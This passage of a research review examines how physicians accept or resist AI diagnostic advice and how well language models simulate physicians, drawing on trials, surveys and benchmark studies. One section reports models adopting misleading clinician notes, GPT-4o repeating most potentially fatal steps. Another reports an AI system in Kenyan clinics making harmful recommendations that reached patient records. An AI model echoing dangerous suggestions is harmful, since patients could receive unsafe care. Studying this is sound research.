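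Both rates differed greatly depending on whether the physician judged that at least one cited source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right, uptake was 76.9% with such a source and 34.0% without one. When CORA was wrong, resistance was 34.8% with such a source and 92.0% without one. In 15 of the 23 decisions where CORA was wrong but a source seemed to support it, the physician gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

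The study can't establish that citations caused the change. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer and just before deciding whether to switch, so someone already inclined to agree may have read the passage generously. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly vary the quality of the citations, and they point out that the resistance figures come from only 48 decisions. They also had no group that looked at each question again without the assistant, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering the question. Whatever the pattern's cause, a simulated physician who sees the AI's answer without its sources can't reproduce it.

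Asking physicians how much they would rely on an AI is easier than observing their reliance, but the answers are harder to interpret. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians ranked the answers of three AI configurations to 315 cases by how willing they would be to adopt them. The study counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance. But the physicians had to rank one answer first even when all three were wrong, so the count does not show how often a physician would have acted on bad advice.

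### From reliance to team accuracy

The two rates are useful because, with a count of who is right to begin with, they give the accuracy of physician and AI together:

team accuracy = both right + (AI alone right × uptake) + (physician alone right × resistance)

Suppose that in 100 cases the physician and the AI are both right in 50, only the AI is right in 25 and only the physician in 10. In the other 15, neither is. Physicians working alone score 60. With the rates from the CORA study, they score

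50 + (25 × 0.643) + (10 × 0.646) ≈ 72.5

If a simulated physician replaces them and always chooses the right answer when physician and AI disagree and one of them is right, uptake and resistance are both 1, and the score is 50 + 25 + 10 = 85. The simulated benefit is 25 points, twice the 12.5 that physicians would get.

With a weaker assistant, the error is worse than exaggeration. Let both be right in 50 cases again, but the AI alone in only 5 and the physician alone in 30. Physicians now score 80 without help, and with the assistant they score

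50 + (5 × 0.643) + (30 × 0.646) ≈ 72.6

Physicians score more than seven points lower with the assistant, because its advice leads them to abandon about eleven right answers and correct only about three wrong ones. The ideal simulated physician still scores 85, an apparent gain of five points. A developer who trusted the simulation would therefore release a tool that lowers physicians' scores.

| Score out of 100 | Stronger assistant | Weaker assistant |
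|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 60 | 80 |
| AI alone | 75 | 55 |
| Physicians with the AI, at the measured rates | 72.5 | 72.6 |
| Simulated physician who always picks the right side | 85 | 85 |
| Simulated physician who accepts everything | 75 | 55 |

The ideal simulated physician gives the two assistants the same score, although one helps physicians and the other harms them. The simulated physician who accepts all advice correctly shows which assistant helps and which harms, but greatly overstates the harm the weaker one would do.

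More generally, an assistant raises accuracy when the errors it corrects outnumber the errors it introduces:

AI alone right × uptake > physician alone right × (1 − resistance)

At the measured rates, the AI avoids doing harm only if it alone is right at least 0.55 times as often as the physician alone is right. CORA was well above this threshold, with 171 cases where only the AI was right and 48 where only the physician was. In the second example the ratio is one to six, so physicians' resistance to wrong advice would have to reach about 89% before the AI stopped doing harm.

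Sampling error in the two rates is too small to reverse the result in either example. The 95% confidence intervals run from 56.9 to 71.4% for uptake and from 51.0 to 78.4% for resistance. If both rates were at the top of their intervals, physicians using the weaker assistant would score about 77, below their unaided 80. If both were at the bottom, physicians using the stronger assistant would score about 69, above their unaided 60.

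The formula assumes that physicians never abandon an answer that the AI shares, and that two wrong answers never lead to a right one. Either assumption could fail, but both hold up well in the CORA study. For its 736 decisions, the formula gives 83.4% correct, and the actual figure was 82.6%. The whole difference comes from six decisions in which physician and assistant were both right and the physician changed to a wrong answer. None of the 44 decisions that began with both wrong ended right. Because the rates come from the same data, this comparison tests only the formula's structure, not whether the rates apply elsewhere. The assumption about two wrong answers may also hold better for multiple-choice questions than for real conversations, which can bring up a diagnosis that neither side had at first.

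A more doubtful assumption is that physicians would treat a poor assistant as they treated CORA. CORA was wrong in about one decision in eight, while the weaker assistant in the example is wrong in 45 cases out of 100. Physicians who repeatedly noticed its mistakes would presumably trust it less, and the loss would then be smaller than seven points. But they might not notice the mistakes, since Chanda and colleagues never told their physicians which answers were right.

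The formula also requires the physician to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Otherwise, the physician has no initial answer to keep or abandon, and neither rate can be observed directly.

### The same model in a different workflow

How much physicians gain from an assistant can depend on whether they or the assistant give an opinion first, and on what happens afterwards. The early trials used GPT-4, now an old model, through an ordinary chat window. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in a 2024 trial on diagnosis by Goh, Gallo and their colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores. The model alone, however, had a median score of 92%, against 74% for physicians with conventional resources.

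The same model did help with decisions about treatment and further tests. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 92 physicians to work with or without GPT-4 on five written cases that had no single right answer. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on the experts' marking scheme, those without it scored 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Physicians using GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. The paper concedes that longer answers may account for some of the improvement, because the scheme gave points for good answers but deducted none for bad ones. Physicians with GPT-4 thus nearly matched the model alone on one kind of task but fell well short of it on another, so a simulated physician calibrated on either trial would have predicted the other's results wrongly.

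Everett and colleagues reused the diagnostic cases from 2024 but changed how physicians and the model worked together. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case separately from the physician, then write a synthesis showing where the two agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each proposed diagnosis. Of 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave their own first. The average score was 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. GPT-4 alone averaged 87% in the paper's main analysis (the abstract gives 90%, close to the median of 89.5%), which was not significantly better than either group using the AI.

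The paper credits the improvement since 2024 to the new workflow, because the cases and scoring were the same and the model alone did about as well as before. That is plausible, but the two trials ran at different times, and physicians may have gained experience with AI in between. The trial's two results also deserve different weight. The physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answers scored 75% at first and 82% afterward, but the 82% includes whatever they would have gained from a second look alone. The group that saw the AI's answers first made no earlier attempt. Its 85% can be compared with the other group's 75%, and the two groups were assigned at random.

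Here too, the averages don't show that some scores got worse. Among physicians who got the AI's opinion second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

A simulated physician tuned to match one trial may be wrong for the next version of the product, even if the underlying model stays the same, because a new layout or order of steps can change how physicians accept or resist the AI's advice. In this trial, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second.

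### When the physician changes the advice

The order of work also affected the AI's analysis, which was supposed to be independent of the physician's. Everett and colleagues examined 58 of their cases and found that the AI included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it went first, and in 48% when it had already read the physician's answer.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the effect on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran eight models in 21 configurations that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model diagnosed each case alone, then again after reading an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one. In another condition, it read a misleading list that omitted the right diagnosis. They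 always instructed the model to do its own analysis.

On average, the expert's list made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the right diagnosis, and the misleading list made them 5.4 points less likely. A model could get the improvement by copying the expert's list, which makes it less impressive. The loss from the misleading list varied widely. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting lost nothing. In the GPT-5 family, models that reasoned for longer were harder to mislead, but the Claude models showed no such trend.

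The misleading notes also contained next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest, some of them dangerous. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro at the same high setting repeated 11.1%. When the researchers kept only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of 20 runs, the average for potentially fatal steps fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also recovered accuracy in the three models tested.

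This also undermines another assumption of the team formula, that the AI's answer is fixed before the physician says anything. In the first example above, only the AI was right in 25 cases. If it abandoned its answer in five of those after reading the physician's wrong one, neither would be right, and the team's score would fall from 72.5 to 69.3. The team gains less when a physician who is right corrects the AI. Each correction adds about 0.35 of a case, the chance that the physician would otherwise have accepted the AI's wrong answer.

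A simulated physician in a two-way conversation must therefore make the same mistakes as real physicians and respond to advice as they do. If the model playing the physician is a better diagnostician than real physicians, it will give the assistant better hints, and the assistant will look more accurate than it would be in a clinic. Lopez and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the clinician's notes in advance. This method shows how an assistant reacts to a given mistake, but not how often physicians would make it. Lopez and colleagues also tested how clinicians' notes from the trial by Everett and colleagues affected a model's diagnoses. GPT-4o's list included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 8.3% of runs without the notes and 79.4% with them.

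### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Written cases leave out working conditions such as a queue of waiting patients, and there is less evidence on what clinicians do with AI advice at work. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a model built into the record system commented on clinicians' notes. Of 115 harmful AI recommendations, 67 ended up in the final clinical record, a figure cited in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

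The reviewers found that 99% of the model's management guidance followed local guidelines, but 7.8% of encounters (115) included an actively harmful recommendation. In 58% of those encounters, the harmful recommendation reached the record. In another 118 encounters, the finished record no longer contained a risk present in the clinician's first notes. In 62% of all encounters, the clinician changed nothing after the model's comments.

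The 58% shows that a clinician's presence did not reliably keep harmful advice out of the record, so a simulated supervisor who caught nearly all of it would misrepresent these clinics. The figure is not a rate of failed resistance in the sense used above, because resistance counts only cases in which the clinician was right to begin with, and some of these clinicians might have made the same mistake without the AI. A recommendation in the record also does not prove that a patient received the treatment.

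A later trial in the same clinic network found the opposite problem: clinicians often didn't fully follow good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), 103 clinical officers worked with or without the AI by random assignment. Clinical officers practise after a three-year diploma and are not physicians. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the system's most serious alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought their choice was justified in only 28.4%.

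Reviewers were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinical officer had used the AI. Yet among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of those whose clinical officer had the AI and 2.0% of those whose clinical officer did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Failures were rare in both groups, and many primary care patients recover whatever the diagnosis, which leaves little room for better decisions to improve health within two weeks. Even if a simulated clinician had perfectly predicted the quality of the records, the developer could not have learned from it whether patients were better off.

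## Models and clinicians in the same simulated consultation

When a language model and a physician each consult with the same simulated patient, researchers can compare their behavior as well as their accuracy. In most of these experiments, the model is the system under test. But it would probably behave similarly when playing a clinician, so the results also suggest how a model will act when a developer prompts it to be a physician.

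### A model in a training simulator

*Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026), a Wharton School study, connected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to BodyInteract, a simulator that medical students train on. The user sees a patient on screen and has 20 minutes to ask questions, order tests and give treatment while the patient's condition changes, then picks one of four diagnoses. The model played each of four cases 60 times: low blood sugar at home, and pneumonia, stroke and heart failure in an emergency room. The researchers compared its results with those from 14,691 student sessions and from an experienced emergency physician who played each case once.

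| | Model | Students | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood sugar: completed | 100% | 94.9% | Yes |
| Low blood sugar: right diagnosis | 97% | 91% | Yes |
| Low blood sugar: average time | 177 s | 285 s | 263 s |
| Pneumonia: completed | 88.3% | 77.8% | Yes |
| Pneumonia: right diagnosis | 55% | 94% | Yes |
| Pneumonia: average time | 443 s | 620 s | 725 s |
| All three emergency cases: completed | 95.0% | 89.3% | 2 of 3 |
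| All three emergency cases: right diagnosis | 82.8% | 83.6% | Both completed cases |
| All three emergency cases: average time | 303 s | 484 s | 547 s (completed cases) |

The combined completion rate overstates the students' performance, because 79% of their emergency sessions were on the stroke case, the easiest of the three. Adjusting for this raises the model's lead from 5.7 to 19.8 percentage points. The comparison of times favors the model, since the researchers' software pressed the buttons for it while people had to search through menus. The expert ran out of time on the heart failure case after spending most of the session in those menus.

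Of the model's 31 wrong diagnoses in the emergency cases, 27 came from the pneumonia case. It often diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous whole-body reaction to infection. According to its written reasoning, the patient had pneumonia, but sepsis was the better description. If a simulated physician had the same tendency, an assistant that correctly suggested pneumonia would appear to have failed to persuade the physician.

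The largest difference was in conversation. In the emergency cases, the model carried out 22.15% of the recommended dialogue actions, compared with 61.88% for people. On the pneumonia case, the expert began by talking to the patient, while the model usually started several treatments first. The model lost little by skipping the recommended dialogue because the simulator lets users complete a case without it. Skipping it would do much more harm to an assistant that depends on the physician to report the patient's story.

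The model also spent more on tests than the expert, averaging $660 against $346 in the two emergency cases that the expert completed. These costs use prices from an insurer's fee schedule. Only one expert took part, so the gap may partly reflect that physician's thrift. The paper describes the model as ordering fewer tests than students, but gives no cost figure for students.

Meincke and colleagues chose not to tune the model to imitate physicians. Telling it to talk more might well have raised the 22%, so the figure describes the model's default behaviour rather than a limit on what a simulated physician can do.

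### Asking questions and ordering examinations

Models diagnose less accurately when they have to get the facts by interviewing a patient. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 examination cases into interviews with a simulated patient and tested fifteen models as the doctor. GPT-4o named the right diagnosis in 67% of cases when it had the structured record and in 32% when it had to interview the patient. All fifteen models were less accurate in the interviews, by 13 to 39 percentage points.

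Almost all of the models' questions were relevant to the case, but the models collected only 10 to 37% of the items in the record. Most models usually stopped before the 20-turn limit. Accuracy rose with more turns but levelled off after 6 to 12. On 60 hard cases, resident physicians interviewed the same simulated patient and reached 48% accuracy, nearly double that of the models. The residents' questions were more targeted and less generic than the models'.

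Many of those models are old, but GPT-5.5 had similar trouble in psychiatry. In *MentalHospital*, by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), models, experts and trainees examined simulated patients built from real psychiatric records.

| | GPT-5.5 | Trainees | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 69% | 78% | 82% |
| Examinations requested | 23% | 71% | 92% |
| Specific disorder | 50% | 73% | 83% |

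The examination score measures how many of the examinations in the patient's record the clinician or model requested. This favors clinicians who know what psychiatric hospitals routinely order, so the gap between clinicians and the model may overstate the model's weakness.

In BodyInteract, the Wharton simulator, the model's tests cost nearly twice as much as the expert's, while in the psychiatric consultations of *MentalHospital*, GPT-5.5 requested a quarter as many of the expected examinations as the experts did. The models, the specialty or the interface could explain the difference. BodyInteract lists the available tests on a menu, whereas in *MentalHospital* the doctor has to think of them. A developer therefore can't assume that a simulated physician that orders too many tests in one setting will do so in another.

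### Grades from a paediatric examination

Medical schools assess students' bedside skills with short acted consultations called stations. In *AI-Simulated Clinical Consultations* (2025), Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues took four paediatric stations written for fourth-year students at Leeds and had GPT-3.5 Turbo play the doctor, the patient or parent, and the examiner. Three paediatric consultants and the model examiner graded the simulated doctor from the transcripts. The possible grades were clear fail, borderline, clear pass, very good pass and excellent pass.

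| Station | Consultant 1 | Consultant 2 | Consultant 3 | Model examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns about the MMR vaccine | Very good pass | Very good pass | Clear pass | Clear pass |
| Explaining a meningitis diagnosis | Borderline | Borderline | Clear fail | Borderline |
| Managing self-harm | Borderline | Clear pass | Clear fail | Clear fail |
| Harmless heart murmur | Clear pass | Clear pass | Clear pass | Borderline |

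Three patient volunteers also assessed the conversations. In 20 of 24 ratings, they agreed that the doctor showed empathy, but in their comments they described wordy, repetitive answers and formulaic, impersonal replies. They also noticed a tick-box approach, in which the doctor moved to the next question without letting the patient elaborate. The doctor responded to a mother worried about the MMR vaccine by citing medical journals and the number of children in each study.

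Saggar and colleagues' prompt had asked for comprehensive answers, which explains some of the wordiness. But it had also asked for a closing summary and sources of further information, and the assessors found both lacking. In the self-harm station, the doctor never asked the teenage girl about drugs or sexual relationships, which are standard parts of that history. Each station had only one conversation, and the consultants gave the self-harm conversation three different grades, so the table is a rough guide to the model's average performance.

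The study used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Newer models have far more medical knowledge, but some of the stylistic differences remain. In *MentalHospital*, GPT-5.5 scored higher than the experts for empathy (1.50 against 1.22) and lower for professional interviewing (3.63 against 4.25), both on five-point scales. The scores came from model graders that Yang and colleagues had trained to match specialists.

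In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), clinicians' messages to simulated patients averaged 15.6 words and a model's averaged 22.2. All of the model's messages contained a question, compared with 91% of the clinicians', though people often learn more by letting a patient talk. Afterwards, the clinicians marked 50% of the assessment items as unclear or not addressed, while the model marked only 22% that way and so gave definite answers more often. A simulated physician with the same tendency may consult the assistant with a firm conclusion when a real physician would still be undecided.

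Models that imitate people generally tend to write more than people do. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had GPT-4o and 30 people revise summaries for different readers. GPT-4o's versions for children averaged 157 tokens (words or pieces of words), while people's averaged 88.

### What a persona prompt changes

The simplest way to make a model act as a physician is to tell it that it is one. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, tested this instruction on five medical models, which had to send each patient home, to routine care or to emergency care. Telling the models they were emergency physicians or nurses raised accuracy on emergency cases by up to about 20 percentage points but lowered it on primary care cases by about 10 points.

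The medical personas also made the models choose emergency care more often. A lower threshold for sending patients to hospital would produce the same pattern of more right answers on urgent cases and fewer on routine ones, so the personas may have made the models more cautious without improving their judgement.

Prompting the models for a temperament worked less well. Two of them chose emergency care slightly more often when the prompt described a bold physician than when it described a cautious one, the opposite of what a developer would expect. One of the two, Google's MedGemma, chose emergency care in 87% of cases with the bold prompt and 85% with the cautious one.

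Giving a model an expert role in the prompt can improve its diagnoses. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a study of epilepsy, gave models increasingly specialised roles, from medical assistant to neurologist to expert epileptologist. GPT-4's performance improved by 13.68%, and its confidence also rose. A developer could presumably use a less specialised role to simulate a less accurate physician, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model would make the same kinds of mistakes as a less experienced physician.

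*Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning* (Harada, 2026) came closest to simulating a hurried doctor. GPT-5.2 Pro assessed 28 invented emergency cases under four prompts, twice each. The prompts described the doctor as busy or unhurried, and as putting either safety or efficiency first. In four of the cases, the quick course of action was dangerous, for example giving anti-clotting drugs for chest pain before ruling out a tear in the aorta.

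| Doctor in the prompt | Tests proposed | Right first diagnosis | Unsafe plans in the dangerous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, safety first | 4.32 | 100% | 0 of 8 |
| Unhurried, efficiency first | 3.00 | 92.9% | 0 of 8 |
| Busy, safety first | 3.38 | 100% | 0 of 8 |
| Busy, efficiency first | 1.95 | 89.3% | 8 of 8 |

Prompting the model to act busy made it propose fewer tests, as a developer would hope, but did not by itself make it unsafe. It became unsafe only when prompted to be both hurried and efficient, and then it failed every time. A hurried physician would more plausibly make such a mistake only some of the time. Harada had no physicians for comparison, so the experiment shows that a prompt can make a model act hurried, but not that the model then behaves like a hurried physician.

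Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, gave seven models a survey that 137 primary care physicians had answered in 2017, assigning them personas matched to the physicians' age, sex and experience. The respondents chose which preventive services to raise in a 40-minute visit, or in five minutes at the end of a short one. With less time, both physicians and models concentrated on services that save more years of life. But the models resembled the physicians less in short visits, where the median correlation between their rankings was 0.82, compared with 0.91 in long visits.

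### Prompting for biased reasoning

Another way to get realistic mistakes is to prompt a model to show the biases that cause them. *AgentClinic* (2024) told doctor agents to reason with biases such as giving too much weight to a recent diagnosis. GPT-4 was more accurate than Mixtral-8x7B but worse at playing a biased physician. Its accuracy fell only from 52% to 50.3%, and its responses tended to reject the bias. Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy fell from 37% to 29%, and its responses sometimes focused on a recent diagnosis and ignored new symptoms.

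In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) interrupted a GPT-4.1 doctor agent with misleading suggestions, each carrying one of nine biases. They tested 50 cases and interrupted the agent when its working diagnosis was shifting most. Accuracy ranged from 44 to 52%, compared with 50% without interruption. Overconfidence was the most harmful bias, but it led to only three fewer correct diagnoses. A misleading suggestion with no added bias gave 48% accuracy, so there is little sign that the biases had any further effect.

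Models can also make mistakes that physicians make, such as anchoring on a wrong assumption. In an example from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly assumed that HIV explained a patient's weak immune system. It then fixed on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV, and missed the more likely diagnosis, a return of the patient's lymphoma.

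*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that physicians and models can make the same type of error on different cases. Fatigue and recently seen patients affect physicians, whereas a model's accuracy can change when the same facts come in a different order. A developer who wants to know where an assistant will fail in use needs a simulated physician that makes errors on the same patients as real physicians would.

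### The competence problem

A simulated physician can also be too good, because much of an assistant's value comes from correcting mistakes, and a physician who makes fewer of them leaves less to correct. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 alone outscored physicians with conventional resources, and today's models are much stronger.

Take the stronger assistant from the earlier example, which is right in 75 cases out of 100 and raises real physicians' score from 60 to about 72.5. Now let a model that scores 90 alone play the physician. Suppose that both are right in 72 cases, only the assistant in 3 and only the simulated physician in 18. At the CORA study's rates of uptake and resistance, the score with the assistant is

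72 + (3 × 0.643) + (18 × 0.646) ≈ 85.6

An assistant that adds 12.5 points for real physicians appears to subtract 4.4 in the simulation. Even if the simulated physician always picked the correct side of a disagreement, the gain would be only three points. The developer might discard a useful product because the simulated physician had little to gain from it.

Education researchers have studied this problem more directly because they use models to play pupils. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot "unknow" what it has learned, so expert knowledge shapes its answers even when it plays a beginner. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real students averaged 68.7% on a test, while the most capable simulated students scored nearly 98%. In both open and commercial model families, more capable models simulated students less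 well. Random guessing matched the spread of the students' scores more closely than any leading model did.

A physician is much closer to a model's level of knowledge than a schoolchild is, so the problem should be milder in medicine, though it also depends on the task. A strong model will probably make too few mistakes when it is given a written case. The results from Mohamed and colleagues suggest that it may make too many when it has to interview a patient, because it fails to collect the facts. The same model could therefore understate an assistant's benefit in a study that uses written cases and overstate it in one that uses interviews.

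### Restoring realistic mistakes

Using a weaker model whose unaided accuracy matches physicians' is not enough, because the assistant's benefit depends on which cases the physician gets wrong. Two simulated physicians who both score 60 would pass the same accuracy check, but they could benefit differently from an assistant that is right in 75 cases. If the assistant is right wherever the first physician is, and also in 15 other cases, the gain is 15 × 0.643, or about 10 points. If the second physician's mistakes overlap as little as possible with the assistant's, the gain is about 17 points.

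Weak models also make errors that physicians don't, such as inventing diagnosis codes in the MedSyn study. Mixtral accepted the biases in *AgentClinic*, but its accuracy without them was 37%, and *AgentClinic* did not compare its mistakes with physicians'.

Restricting the model's information is more promising, since real physicians also work with incomplete information. *Towards Valid Student Simulation* recommends stating exactly which concepts, strategies and resources the simulated person can use, along with the gaps and misconceptions behind their errors. In medicine, withholding parts of the record lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 67% to 32%. But the residents performed better with the same simulated patient, even though they had equal access to information. Withholding facts also cannot imitate a physician who has all of them and misjudges the case, and it brings back MedSyn's problem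 that an assistant can help just by passing on the missing facts.

Adding detail about the person being played can also make the imitation less realistic. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), models playing novices reasoned more coherently and at greater length than real novices, and more context widened the gap. A model given a long biography of a tired junior doctor might describe the tiredness fluently while still reasoning soundly about medicine.

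Training on clinicians' records addresses the cause more directly, because the model learns from what physicians did instead of from an instruction to be fallible. This training should carry over the physicians' mistakes. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) explains that a model that learns to predict the treatment plan from the rest of a clinician's note will imitate the standard of care, including any ways in which that care is poor. Developers of a simulated physician want it to reproduce these flaws, although they would be a defect in a model that gives treatment advice.

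The method is feasible at large scale. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the intensive care records of 127,332 patients, and the records it generated closely matched real ones. They built the model to forecast the course of a patient's illness, so their result is only indirect evidence about simulating a physician. A close match between records doesn't show that the model would make the same mistakes as the clinician on a given patient.

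Most records also lack evidence of how physicians would respond to an AI's advice, because they show only what physicians did without it. *StudentSim* (2026), which trains models to simulate learners, leaves open a similar question about how closely a simulated student's behaviour after guidance matches the real student's. It proposes controlled studies in which real students get the same guidance. The equivalent data for physicians would be a physician's opinions on the same patient, recorded before and after the AI's advice.

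## Surveys of how far physicians and models disagree

A simulated physician that made all of one real physician's mistakes would still represent only that physician, but an assistant in use has to work with many physicians, who would not all treat the same patient in the same way. Suppose an assistant recommends surgery, and 18 of 25 physicians would have chosen surgery anyway. In this case, a developer most needs to learn how the other seven, who start out opposed, respond to the advice. A simulated physician that always favours surgery would agree with the assistant, so the test would provide no evidence about those seven.

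Running the simulation a thousand times gives a more precise estimate of what one model does, but it does not show how much physicians differ. A developer who counts the runs as a thousand physicians will report a margin of error that is far too small. In several surveys, clinicians and models answered the same questions, and the results indicate how much variation a simulation loses.

### Fifty dilemmas

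Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 physicians in the United States and to 12 models. The dilemmas, which make up a benchmark called ValuePrism, have no right answers. In one case, a very premature newborn on a ventilator has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want treatment to continue, but several clinicians worry that it has become disproportionate. Respondents choose between continuing intensive care and removing the breathing tube to give comfort care. GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 they reviewed, often because the decision depended mainly on clinical evidence rather than competing values.

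Each physician answered each case once, while each model answered each case ten times at a setting that lets its answers vary. The persona prompt described the model as an experienced physician advising a patient.

Decision entropy measures how split a set of such answers is. If a share p of the answers favours the first option,

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy rises quickly once any physician dissents, so an 18-to-7 split (p = 0.72) gives an entropy of 0.341 + 0.514 = 0.855.

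| Split of 25 physicians | Decision entropy |
|---|---|
| 25 to 0 | 0 |
| 24 to 1 | 0.242 |
| 18 to 7 | 0.855 |
| 13 to 12 | 0.999 |

The median for the physicians was 0.855, so the 18-to-7 split was typical. For 11 of the 12 models the median was zero, so all ten answers were the same in at least half of the cases. Ten runs are enough to establish the difference, because if a model's answers had varied in the proportion 18 to 7, all ten would have agreed less than 4% of the time.

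The models' answers also varied no more on the cases that divided physicians. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' averaged −0.005 across models and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. Many of the models' entropies were zero, so there was little variation to correlate with the physicians'. Still, a developer could not have used a model's entropy to find the cases on which physicians would disagree.

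The physicians' entropy, though, measures disagreement between people, while the models' entropy measures how much one model's answers vary when it is asked repeatedly. Chandak and colleagues asked each physician only once, and a physician who faced the same dilemma ten times might also give the same answer every time. An entropy of zero therefore doesn't show that a model is unrealistic as an individual physician, but it is a mistake to treat the model's repeated answers as those of a panel.

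When the researchers removed the instruction to choose and retested ten of the models, the answers remained consistent. About 99% of responses still recommended one of the options, and the median entropy was still zero. Rephrasing the sentences about values also had little effect, changing fewer than 9% of three models' answers, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. Reversing those sentences, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment, changed 23%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model that the researchers tested in July 2026, gave nearly unanimous answers in 46 of the 50 cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2.

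The models' explanations mentioned 86% of the values at stake on average, with both sides of the dilemma counted equally. A single answer can therefore look like a careful weighing of the options, and someone reading it would not notice that the model reaches the same conclusion nearly every time.

### Different personas and shorter visits

One way to add variety is to give each run a different persona, as Avnat and colleagues did in their preventive-care survey, with 137 personas for each model. Physicians and models rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to raise each service with two invented patients. The models' ratings varied much less than the physicians', as measured by standard deviation.

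| Patient and time available | Physicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| First patient, 40 minutes | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| First patient, 5 minutes | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Second patient, 40 minutes | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Second patient, 5 minutes | 1.33 | 0.53 |

By the median across services, physicians' ratings varied about twice as much as the models' in the long visit and about two and a half times as much in the short visit. Physicians with five minutes have to leave out most services, and they presumably leave out different ones. The models' ratings were only slightly more varied in the short visit than in the long one. A simulated panel would therefore be least realistic for hurried consultations, which are common in practice.

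The physicians' and models' averages were also furthest apart where physicians disagreed with each other. The models matched the physicians in 94% of comparisons when at least three-quarters of the physicians made the same choice about a service, but in 21% when the physicians were more divided. For example, 38% of physicians said they would probably or definitely bring up diet, exercise and weight advice in the short visit, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians.

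Some of the spread in the physicians' answers may come from carelessness in filling out a long questionnaire, and a developer has no reason to reproduce that part. Several of the models were also small, inexpensive versions, such as GPT-5-mini. But the ValuePrism models included the leading companies' main models of early 2026, and their answers were just as uniform.

Richer personas may not solve the problem. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play 500 American adults, using summaries of profiles that each recorded more than 500 characteristics. GPT-4 rated ten statements about distrust of the health care system, and its answers to every statement varied less than those of 400 jurors in an earlier survey. On whether medical records stay private, the standard deviation was 0.32 for the simulated adults and 1.18 for the jurors.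 The jurors were not the people GPT-4 was imitating, and these results do not concern physicians' judgement. They suggest, however, that a model's answers can stay close to the middle of the scale even when it is given a long biography.

### Changes that should not matter

Models' answers sometimes vary, but for reasons that affect physicians less. In two studies led by Abinitha Gourabathina at MIT, researchers changed a patient's gender, or made the patient's message sound more emotional or less certain, while trying to keep the medical facts the same. In both studies, they asked three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, and needed a test, referral or other medical resource.

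*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models, which were told in the prompt that they were physicians, with 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. Three students read each of the 800 case versions, and their agreement was modest (kappa 0.2 to 0.4). In the comparisons of gender and tone, the students reached full agreement about 14% less often than the models, but the difference was not statistically significant. Changes of gender and tone altered the models' recommendations more than the students'.

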